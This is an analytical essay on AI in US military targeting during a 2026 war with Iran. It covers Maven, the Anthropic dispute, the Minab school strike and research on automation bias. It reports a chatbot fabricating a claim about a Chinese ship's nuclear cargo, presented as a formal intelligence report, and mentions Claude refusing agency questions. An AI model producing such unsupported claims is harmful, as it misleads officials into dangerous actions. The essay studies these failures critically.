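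Vice Admiral Whitworth gave the figure of 1,000 recommendations an hour at a Palantir event in March, describing Maven's capacity rather than its output in Iran. At that rate, Maven could produce 13,000 recommendations in 13 hours, yet American forces took 38 days to strike that many targets. Presumably they were limited more by aircraft, munitions and human attention than by a shortage of recommendations. In Probasco's earlier study, army leaders hoped to make 1,000 decisions an hour. A recommendation is much easier to produce than a decision, because a program can recommend striking a mill without finding out who works there.

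The first-day count is also weaker evidence for AI than it seems. Air-defence sites and headquarters don't move much, and American planners had probably listed many of them years before anyone connected a language model to Maven. Fast software should make more difference later, when the remaining targets move or hide. But the daily rate of strikes fell over the 38 days, and the totals don't show how much AI slowed the fall. None of the figures includes the number of mistaken strikes or the time spent reviewing a target.

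### Changing the model during the war

On 27 February, the day before the war, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Harris and Cho, it refused partly because it did not believe the best current models were reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, declared the company a supply-chain risk. It allowed six months for removing the company's products, and staff were still using Claude in the first weeks of the war.

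Removing Claude at once would have been difficult. The Post reported that commanders had become so dependent on the system that, if Anthropic's chief executive told the military to stop using it, the government would use its powers to keep the technology until a replacement was ready. This dependence makes mistakes more dangerous. The soldiers in Probasco's study could switch off an image-recognition algorithm when they saw its accuracy drop. A headquarters that can't get through its reports without a language model will find it much harder to switch the model off, even if an officer notices that the summaries have got worse.

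The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by 10 September and expected to move the rest by the end of the month (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Constantin adds that Palantir's work on Maven had switched months earlier. When a television interviewer asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was still using Claude, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities," which does not rule out other uses (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

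The lawsuits have not ended. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

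The appeals court discussed whether Claude would refuse requests, which is a different kind of reliability from the kind that matters for summaries. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and argued that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved such problems. Refusals are a reasonable concern in a war, but an officer notices one immediately and can ask a colleague or use another model. She may never notice that a summary has left out the linguist's note, and a model that never refuses could leave it out just as often.

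The new model may make different mistakes, so analysts who had learned which of Claude's summaries to check could now be checking the wrong ones. A basic comparison of the two models would not take long. Suppose the old model got 2 per cent of its claims wrong, and the staff wanted to know whether the new one gets 4 per cent wrong. A standard formula gives the number of claims to check from each model:

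$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 1{,}140.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates, 0.02 and 0.04. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where there is none and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. With 50 claims in a two-page summary, the staff would need about 23 summaries from each model. At a minute per claim, one analyst would take about 38 hours to check them all. She would need more summaries if the errors cluster, and a separate test for omissions, but six months is ample time for both. Michael's figure of 90 per cent measures how much work the Pentagon had moved, not how often the models made errors.

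### More users and more uses

Maven spread quickly while its language models were changing. On 9 March Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, signed a memo to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, which would give it stable long-term funding. James Mazol, another senior Pentagon official, said that about 50,000 people were using Maven in January and more than 100,000 in September. He may have been counting accounts, which far outnumbered regular users at Central Command in 2024. Either way, about half of those counted in September had joined since January, so they had little time to learn where the system makes mistakes.

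In June the Marine Corps announced the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN), a reporting tool inside Maven. From 7 July all Marine units had to use it to report their operations (Terrill, 2026, *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*). Marines enter data in set fields instead of writing situation reports, and AI tools combine the entries on a dashboard. Terrill does not describe these tools as language models.

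ODIN could make some of the language models' work unnecessary. In 2024 the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit used a generative model to summarise its situation reports. If every unit enters its fuel as a number, ordinary software can add up the numbers without a model having to find them in prose. This works well for a unit's own fuel, which it can measure, but would work badly for a report that the enemy is carrying "bread", because a cargo field has no obvious place for a linguist's doubt about what the word means.

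By September, Stanley was replacing older systems with Maven and finding uses for it in logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (ExecutiveGov). He said the war had shown the need for better information on munitions stocks. By then GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini, had added models from OpenAI and xAI. On 13 November, the Pentagon renamed Stanley's office the Super Intelligence Office, Newsroom America reported.

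Mazol named computing power as one of the department's biggest challenges. The department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre, so it has asked Congress to pay for data centres of its own. Anyone running tests on real intercepts will also need secure computers, and will have to compete for them with more than 100,000 users.

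## Two errors in 2026: a false report about a ship and a missed note about a school

The officials who praised Maven's speed in the war with Iran gave no count of mistakes, but journalists have reconstructed two. In the spring an analyst used a chatbot to write a report about a Chinese ship, and the chatbot apparently produced a false claim. Officials found the mistake shortly before American forces were due to board the ship. On the first day of the war, American missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab, although an analyst had noticed years earlier that the site had changed. No public evidence shows that a language model caused that strike.

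### The ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, an intelligence report had circulated across the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The claim caused immediate alarm because the United States was fighting a war that it justified by the need to keep nuclear weapons from Iran.

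The false report began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, or cargo list. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about this intelligence. The chatbot combined open-source intelligence with secret government signals intelligence and produced its conclusion about the cargo, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, one of many articles that retell CNN's story. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

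Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that four sources told CNN the military moved to intercept the ship, and two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. Aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered that AI had helped to produce the report and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is a judgement about how China would have responded. Boarding a Chinese merchant ship would very probably have caused a diplomatic crisis, but it would have led to war only if someone had opened fire.

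The retellings differ on important points. In The Indian Express, the analyst fed the intercepts to the chatbot, whereas in most versions the chatbot drew on them itself. An analyst who chose the intercepts had presumably seen them and could have noticed that they didn't support the conclusion, but one who left the software to retrieve them may never have opened them. The Indian Express also credits "more experienced analysts" with catching the mistake, while others mention only officials. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* describes the planned boarding as an attack. All these articles depend on CNN's, so their number doesn't make the story any more certain.

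One of CNN's sources called the mistake a hallucination, which is the right word if nothing in the files suggested nuclear components. But CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so other explanations are possible. For example, the manifest might have listed vacuum pumps, which both food factories and uranium enrichment plants use, and an intercept might have mentioned a buyer in Iran. A chatbot could combine those two accurate facts into a false conclusion. Or the intercept might have been about a different ship with a similar name. To catch the mistake about the pumps, an officer would need to know that they also have non-nuclear uses.

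### Where a check could have stopped the report

Several people could have stopped the chatbot's claim before it reached the boarding party. CNN's sources don't say which checks the staff tried, so every row of this table except the last is a reconstruction of what could have helped.

| Step | Possible check | What it could have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the chatbot | Ask which harmless cargo would fit the same manifest | A conclusion that ignores ordinary explanations |
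| Combining the sources | Open every passage the chatbot used | An invented item, or an intercept about another ship |
| Writing the report | Separate what the manifest lists from what the chatbot inferred | An inference that reads like a fact |
| Sending it out | Have a second analyst read the original intelligence | A mistake that the first analyst missed |
| Planning the interception | Ask the command in Hawaii what its intelligence contained | A claim that the original source would not recognise |
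| Just before boarding | Look closely at the intelligence behind the report | The false claim: this check worked |

Opening the passages would probably have been the easiest check, because it concerned one ship and one manifest, and the analyst already knew where that intelligence came from. A few minutes of reading could have saved the cost of launching the aircraft. Checking became harder after the report went out, because more people had to work out how someone else had reached the conclusion.

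The report's standard format made those later checks less likely. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes the report as the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. They had good reasons to do so, because until recently a finished intelligence report took a person hours to write, and that person had to look at the sources to write it. The format was therefore indirect evidence that somebody had done this work. A chatbot can produce the same headings and phrases in seconds, whether or not anybody has read the manifest. If the analyst had pasted the chatbot's answer into an email, a recipient might well have asked where it came from.

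The model may also have made the claim sound firmer when formatting it, for example by dropping a "possibly". Nobody has published the report, so this is a guess. It is unknown whether the report stated a confidence level or cited its sources.

It would be useful to know why the officials looked again. If the military requires such a review before every boarding, it has a dependable though laborious last check, but if the review happened only because one officer felt uneasy, the next false report may get through. The officials also had more time than they might have had before a missile strike, because aircraft and a boarding party take a while to reach a ship. The boarding party would have seen the cargo, but only after provoking the confrontation.

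### What remains unknown about the ship

CNN's account relies on four unnamed sources. They agree on the main events, which is much better than having one source, but they may all have learned of the affair from the same meeting or memo. Neither Special Operations Command Pacific nor the Pentagon answered CNN's requests for comment. Engadget also asked the Pentagon, but its article includes no reply. No later confirmation, denial or inquiry seems to be public. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the vessel continued its commercial voyage, a plausible detail that other retellings lack.

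CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Its access to secret intercepts suggests a government system, since putting them into an ordinary commercial chatbot would have been a serious security breach. The two may differ little, though. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". Without the name of the model, outsiders cannot test whether it makes this mistake often or whether a newer one would avoid it.

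According to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, one source told CNN that this was not an isolated case but gave no number. Several sources thought that young analysts especially were used to these tools and questioned them too little. This evidence is anecdotal, and older officials often complain about the habits of younger ones. The ship case also does not show how often such errors get through, because journalists can learn of a false report that officials caught, but a false report that nobody checks looks like a true one.

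### The school

On 28 February two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds. The main account of how this happened is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation from September. Its sources, who include officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The Trump administration at first blamed Iran, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

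Counts of the dead vary.

| Source of the count | Dead in all | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor in Minab, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Bloomberg, June | Nearly 200 | About 120 |
| Bloomberg, September | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Iranian state media | At least 182 | At least 168 |

The prosecutor's count is the most detailed. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công* reports that United Nations investigators used the same figures, and Amnesty's identical totals probably have the same origin. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives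 the state media's figures as at least 168 children and 14 teachers, a total of 182. State media counted more children than the prosecutor but fewer teachers, so later deaths alone cannot explain the difference.

The building had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the elite wing of Iran's military. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. *CNN για πλήγμα στο σχολείο στο Ιράν*, from the Greek outlet LiFO, reports that dozens of people were playing in the yard in December 2025, less than three months before the strike. Anyone who looked at a recent image had a good chance of noticing that the building was no longer a naval headquarters.

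*U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, June 2026), a Bloomberg article, reports that an analyst remarked on changes at the site in 2019. The analyst wrote the remark in a digital tool that was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Other staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database, and the remark never reached commanders.

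It isn't clear whether the analyst wrote that the building was a school. The article's summary mentions a warning that it had become one, but the text describes only remarks about changes. A note reading "This is now a school" should have led to the site being taken off the list, whereas one reading "new wall and entrance on the north side" would have required someone to work out what the wall was for.

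The targeting database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and that the US Government Accountability Office had pointed to long-standing faults in 2020. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. These ordinary software and record-keeping faults existed long before Maven had a language model.

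### The warnings that did arrive

A CNN report of 7 July makes it much harder to believe that the missed note left commanders with no way of knowing. Three sources said that the targeting system carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date and needed review, and that senior commanders approved some of those targets anyway. According to LiFO, adding such a site to the strike list required a senior officer's approval. Two of CNN's sources said that commanders went ahead for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

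According to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first, and had not finished the fixed ones when the war began. That order makes sense when time is short, because a missile launcher can be moved. But a building's use can change, which makes its description wrong even if its coordinates are still correct.

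The analyst's specific warning never arrived, but a general warning that the record was old apparently did. A general warning is easy to dismiss, because if most of the records on a list are old, the same alert appears beside most of them and doesn't help a commander find the site that has become a school.

No one from the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. The Pentagon had cut these teams by about 90 per cent, and the team at Central Command had gone from ten people to one. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether a review would have raised questions about the site, but mapping nearby civilian buildings was part of the teams' work. Staff can also check the intelligence behind a target in an optional step called target vetting, but it is unclear whether anyone started it for Minab. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, said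 that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

### What the inquiry reportedly says about AI

The officials who described the inquiry to Bloomberg blamed an over-reliance on AI, among other causes. Some Central Command staff expected the AI in Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials did not know why. Staff entered the Minab site, still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into Maven with other possible targets, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven also helped cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes.

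None of this shows that a language model was involved. "AI" in Maven could mean image recognition, a program that ranks targets, or Claude, which was then part of the system. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but it cites no evidence that Claude suggested this one. A language model may have summarised the file on the compound, but even a faithful summary would have repeated the false record.

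Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faulty intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that staff often come to believe a tool does something different from what the contract specifies. An officer who has watched Maven combine more than 150 kinds of data could easily assume that it also compares them.

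In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed human error. The later findings are compatible with this. People failed to update the record, approved an old target and relied on software for a check that its maker said was not part of its function. They made a mistake about AI, which is different from a machine picking a school by itself. The accounts of the inquiry describe people approving a target from a list, although a Ukrainian drone developer quoted in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) saw in the strike a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

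The full report could settle some of this, but the Pentagon has been slow to release it. Investigators submitted it to Central Command in April. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had still not ordered the standard review of the intelligence behind the strike. In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. In October, sources told Bloomberg that top officials meant to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Until the report is public, the claim of over-reliance on AI rests on unnamed officials, though they took part in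 the inquiry.

### Why critics cite both cases against haste

Officials caught the false report about the ship but did not catch that a report about the school had been missed. This may be partly because of how the two claims looked. The claim that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components was startling, and it reached commanders as a single report about a single ship. The Minab site was one of more than 1,000 targets that American forces hit in 24 hours, and planners had no obvious reason to recheck its record, which described exactly the kind of building they wanted to find.

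Critics of the rush to adopt AI can point to both errors. One of CNN's sources said of the false report about the ship that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Some intelligence officials, including supporters of military AI, said these tools put analysts under pressure to produce and share intelligence more quickly. In the Minab case, Bloomberg's sources said the order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to settle on targets.

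This argument holds only if people with more time would have used it to check. The ship case supports that assumption fairly well, because officials found the mistake once they looked. The school case supports it less well than it first appears to, because staff reviewed the building several times between 2019 and 2026 without wartime pressure and still did not correct the record. Haste explains why commanders overrode the last warnings, but not why the record was wrong.

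Checking the opening targets would have been feasible. If an analyst needs half an hour to look at a recent image and search for other remarks about a site, 1,000 sites take 500 hours, or one working day for about 63 analysts. The real list of candidates was probably longer, and half an hour is an assumption. But even if the work took several times as long, it would have delayed some strikes on fixed buildings by days. The military would answer that the first blow had to paralyse Iran before it could respond. That may justify speed against missile launchers and air defences, but it is a weaker reason for striking a compound whose record was years out of date.

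It isn't clear that AI caused the haste. The Trump administration demanded the assault, and commanders might have rushed with paper lists as well. Maven let staff prepare long lists in minutes, so more targets probably got through with the same number of staff, but nobody has shown what Central Command would have done without it. The Pentagon has also made deadly mistakes when working more slowly. In August 2021, it misidentified a target in Kabul and killed ten civilians in a drone strike.

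### Why adopters cite the school as a reason for better search

People who favour more automation draw the opposite lesson from Minab. They argue that software that searched every database could have brought the existing knowledge to the people choosing targets. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag sites for a person to examine. After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for reasons to reject a target. A person familiar with the work said the tools had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but the account doesn't include the number of false alarms or of bad targets that the tools missed.

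This argument holds only if the software can access the remark. Linking two databases would provide that access without a language model. A model becomes useful if the remark describes, say, painted walls and a playing field but never mentions a school, because a keyword search would miss it.

The false report about the ship shows the danger of asking a model to make such connections. The chatbot combined information from separate stores, as adopters wish some software had done at Minab, but it drew a false conclusion. A safer design would show the analyst's own words, with the date, beside the target record. A reviewer can spot an irrelevant remark in seconds, but has to redo the reasoning to find an error in a generated paragraph about what several remarks mean together.

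The number of alerts also matters. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets have become civilian sites. A tool that flags 9 of them, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990, produces about 59 alerts. At half an hour each, four analysts could examine them in a day. A tool that only flags old records might flag 600 of the 1,000, and commanders in a hurry would be much more tempted to override its alerts. Commanders at Minab reportedly did override alerts of this kind, so better search would have saved the children only if somebody had acted on what it found. An officer can still dismiss a warning that a site may be a school, though it is harder to dismiss than a warning that a record is old.

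In the same example, the tool misses one of the ten sites. Before the war, some Central Command staff assumed that Maven would warn them about bad intelligence, although Palantir says this was not its function. Once a tool does give such warnings, more people will assume this, and they will have less reason to check the site it missed.

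## Whether people catch the errors

US Central Command and Palantir defended the use of AI in the war with Iran by saying that people choose and approve the targets. CBS News reported that Anthropic's terms of use also required this. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security wants a human check when lives are at stake, according to The Decoder. A human check makes these systems safer only if the person notices their errors.

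Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). For example, a commander might do nothing about fuel dumps near a river because her summary left them out.

The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which people reject trustworthy advice from a machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give an example from 1988. The combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, decided otherwise and shot it down, killing 290 people. Too much trust can also be deadly. In 2003, failures in automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents with Patriot missiles that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation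 Bias Curve*, blame the accidents partly on an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings.

### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right and whether to describe the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

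After AI advice, people who knew least about AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with some knowledge and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. They may be right, but their measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the low rate among the best informed could reflect either good judgement or stubbornness.

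In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and looked separately at the effect of wrong advice. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the survey group did so in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the estimates are about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the survey group.

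The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1 per cent. The cadets' figure is probably too high. According to the paper, it covers only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets playing five easier rounds, with AI advice in four of the nine possible conditions, would produce about 524 trials with advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer, and the table has 516. If the table includes trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, it counts some cadets as rejecting advice when they had no reason to change their answer.

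The result for wrong advice is encouraging for armies that train their officers well, though the cadets and the public differed in more than training. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The task was also unusually easy to check, because the aircraft and the identification guide were both on the screen, whereas an officer reading about the mill may have only the summary. The design could not measure errors of omission, because participants always received advice before they could act.

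Israeli soldiers showed no automation bias in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which reports two experiments with 2,015 military personnel and a close replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky, who conducted the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference.

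This is the best evidence against the common assumption that soldiers simply approve whatever the machine recommends. But the published summaries report how often participants approved strikes, not how many errors they caught. Soldiers could avoid automation bias by distrusting good and bad recommendations equally, without checking any of them. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) also wondered whether the soldiers behaved differently because researchers were watching. The reader quoted the paper's mention of reports that operators approved suggestions from Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong.

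### An adviser with a good record

Doctors have taken part in more of these experiments than soldiers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
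|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong, although they could see the image themselves. The comparison is with correct suggestions rather than no suggestions, so some of the drop in accuracy comes from losing good advice. In a separate simulation with 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below their unaided level, while correct advice raised it greatly.

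A more accurate model can make fewer errors but leave people worse at catching those that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. If a model gets one summary in a hundred wrong, an officer may read 99 good ones before she reaches one she should doubt.

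Reminding people that they are responsible for a decision may not help them catch errors. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes hiring research in which telling people that the final decision was theirs did not reduce bias, but showing them several separate ratings instead of one overall score did. An intelligence summary could similarly show the source grade, the time and the linguist's doubt separately from the conclusion.

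Doctors who use a chatbot do not always copy its text. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists. The researchers could barely tell the notes of doctors who had its help from the notes of those who did not, which they take as strong evidence that the doctors did not copy its text directly. The doctors could also question the patients themselves, which an intelligence analyst usually can't do.

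### Checking what a model wrote

Few of these experiments involved prose, and *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it reviewed had not directly tested whether fluent text makes automation bias worse. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations affect people's trust in a commercial chatbot's answers. They attached no citations, one or five, and made some of them random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, either because of what they found or because they were already suspicious.

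Many people don't open the sources. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants opened a source for 46 per cent of a chatbot's responses and spent an average of 81 seconds reviewing each one. When the chatbot first asked questions to clarify what they wanted, the average review time fell to 55 seconds, and it also fell for responses that contained errors. The share of responses for which they opened a source fell to 37 per cent, though this drop was not statistically significant. An analyst who has answered a model's questions about the mill may similarly feel that it has understood her and check less.

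Surveys are more encouraging. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38 per cent of participants said they always verified a model's answers, 51 per cent said they did so depending on the situation, and 11 per cent said they never did. But *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) finds that invented references have entered the scientific record, even though scientists have strong professional reasons to verify their references and can look each one up in a minute or so. To avoid counting ordinary typing errors as inventions, the researchers compared the share of references that match no known publication before and after language models came into use.

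Better presentation saves time. *HoT* (2025) reports that 63 students verified answers faster when highlighting linked each answer to the supporting facts in the question. It also cites earlier work in which poor highlights made people less accurate. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025), Roitero, Wright and colleagues gave some fact-checkers full web pages and others machine-written summaries of them. Both groups were about equally accurate, but the group with summaries judged significantly more claims. This supports using summaries, at least for claims that public web pages can settle.

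Medical scribes, programs that record a consultation and draft the doctor's notes, do the work closest to what intelligence staff do with intercepts. O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, reviewed 57 studies of such programs and related tools. In one, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Human checking can therefore work very well, but in a simulation doctors took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, and a doctor checking her own notes has the advantage of having heard the patient.

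### What a reviewer needs

To catch an error, the commander's reviewer needs the original intercept, which secrecy rules may keep from her. She also needs to know the language or have a linguist who can listen to the recording. She needs enough time to read and a reason to doubt a paragraph that looks like all the others. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship eventually had enough time, and they went back to the underlying intelligence.

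Even with all of these, she will find omissions harder to catch than inventions, because a missing note leaves no false sentence to look up. To find one, she has to read the whole file with the commander's question in mind. O'Kane and colleagues report that doctors have the same difficulty, yet omissions made up most of the errors in medical notes. The reported rates were 3.45 per cent of transcript sentences omitted and 1.47 per cent of note sentences invented.

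A reviewer who reads only the summary adds no independent evidence about the mill. Let $T$ be the claim that the shells are there, $S$ the summary and $A$ her approval. If she knows nothing about the mill beyond the summary, her approval depends on its wording and not on what is in the building:

$$P(A \mid S, T) = P(A \mid S, \text{not } T).$$

By Bayes' rule, her approval then leaves the odds that the report is true unchanged. She can correct the grammar, or withhold approval if she notices that two paragraphs contradict each other. She can also add something she happens to know, such as that the mill burned down last year. Unless she has such knowledge, a commander who counts her signature as confirmation makes the same mistake as one who counts a copied report twice.

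### Ten minutes or two

Suppose 20 reviewers each work eight hours without a break, for a total of 9,600 minutes. If they must check 1,000 items, roughly the number of potential targets a day in one outside estimate for the Iran war, they have 9.6 minutes for each. At two minutes a report, a reviewer could read the summary and four of the five reports about the mill. If faster software raises the number of items to 5,000, she has 1.9 minutes for each, which is too little to read one report and less than half the time doctors took to edit one draft note.

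Keeping 9.6 minutes per item would take 100 reviewers. Alternatively, the 20 reviewers could spend 20 minutes on each of the 250 most dangerous items and just under a minute on each of the rest. This is sensible if the staff can tell which items are dangerous. If they choose by reading the summaries, an item whose summary omits its warning will look safe and get the one-minute check.

Many headquarters would add another check. Suppose a reviewer first compares each summary with its sources and later approves the finished report, and that each check misses about 10 per cent of errors. If the two checks failed independently, only about 1 error in 100 would get past both. But the same person does both, and she has a habit of skimming anything with a full set of source links. Say that she skims one item in ten and then misses 80 per cent of the errors at each check, while on the other nine she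 reads carefully and misses 2 per cent. Each check still misses about 10 per cent on average, but the share of errors that passes both is

$$0.1 \times 0.8^2 + 0.9 \times 0.02^2 \approx 0.064.$$

About 6 errors in 100 now get through instead of 1, because both checks fail on the same items. Having a colleague do the second check helps only if he doesn't skim the same items, and he may well skim them too if she trained him. He would help more by reading the reports first, writing down the three facts he considers most important, and only then opening the summary.

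### The tired analyst

People can support human review even if they think reviewers often miss errors. Their strongest argument is that a reviewer can ask a question the system's designers didn't foresee, such as why anyone would deliver a large amount of bread to a village of forty people. The reviewer can also refuse to go ahead. If a headquarters dropped the check because reviewers miss many errors, it would also let through the errors they now catch.

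David Leslie, a professor of ethics and technology at Queen Mary University of London, warned of "cognitive off-loading", according to The Decoder, meaning that people who have to decide on a strike can feel detached from its consequences because they have left the thinking to a machine. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes a more hopeful version, in which the machine handles technical detail so that people can spend more time on larger questions such as compliance with the law of war. This works only if commanders don't fill the saved time with more targets. Shereshevsky points out that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and that armies have often held back partly because they couldn't find or strike everything. In his illustration, people might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year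 and an AI system 50 in a day. A reviewer who has two minutes to decide whether a target is correct is unlikely to ask whether the strike is necessary.

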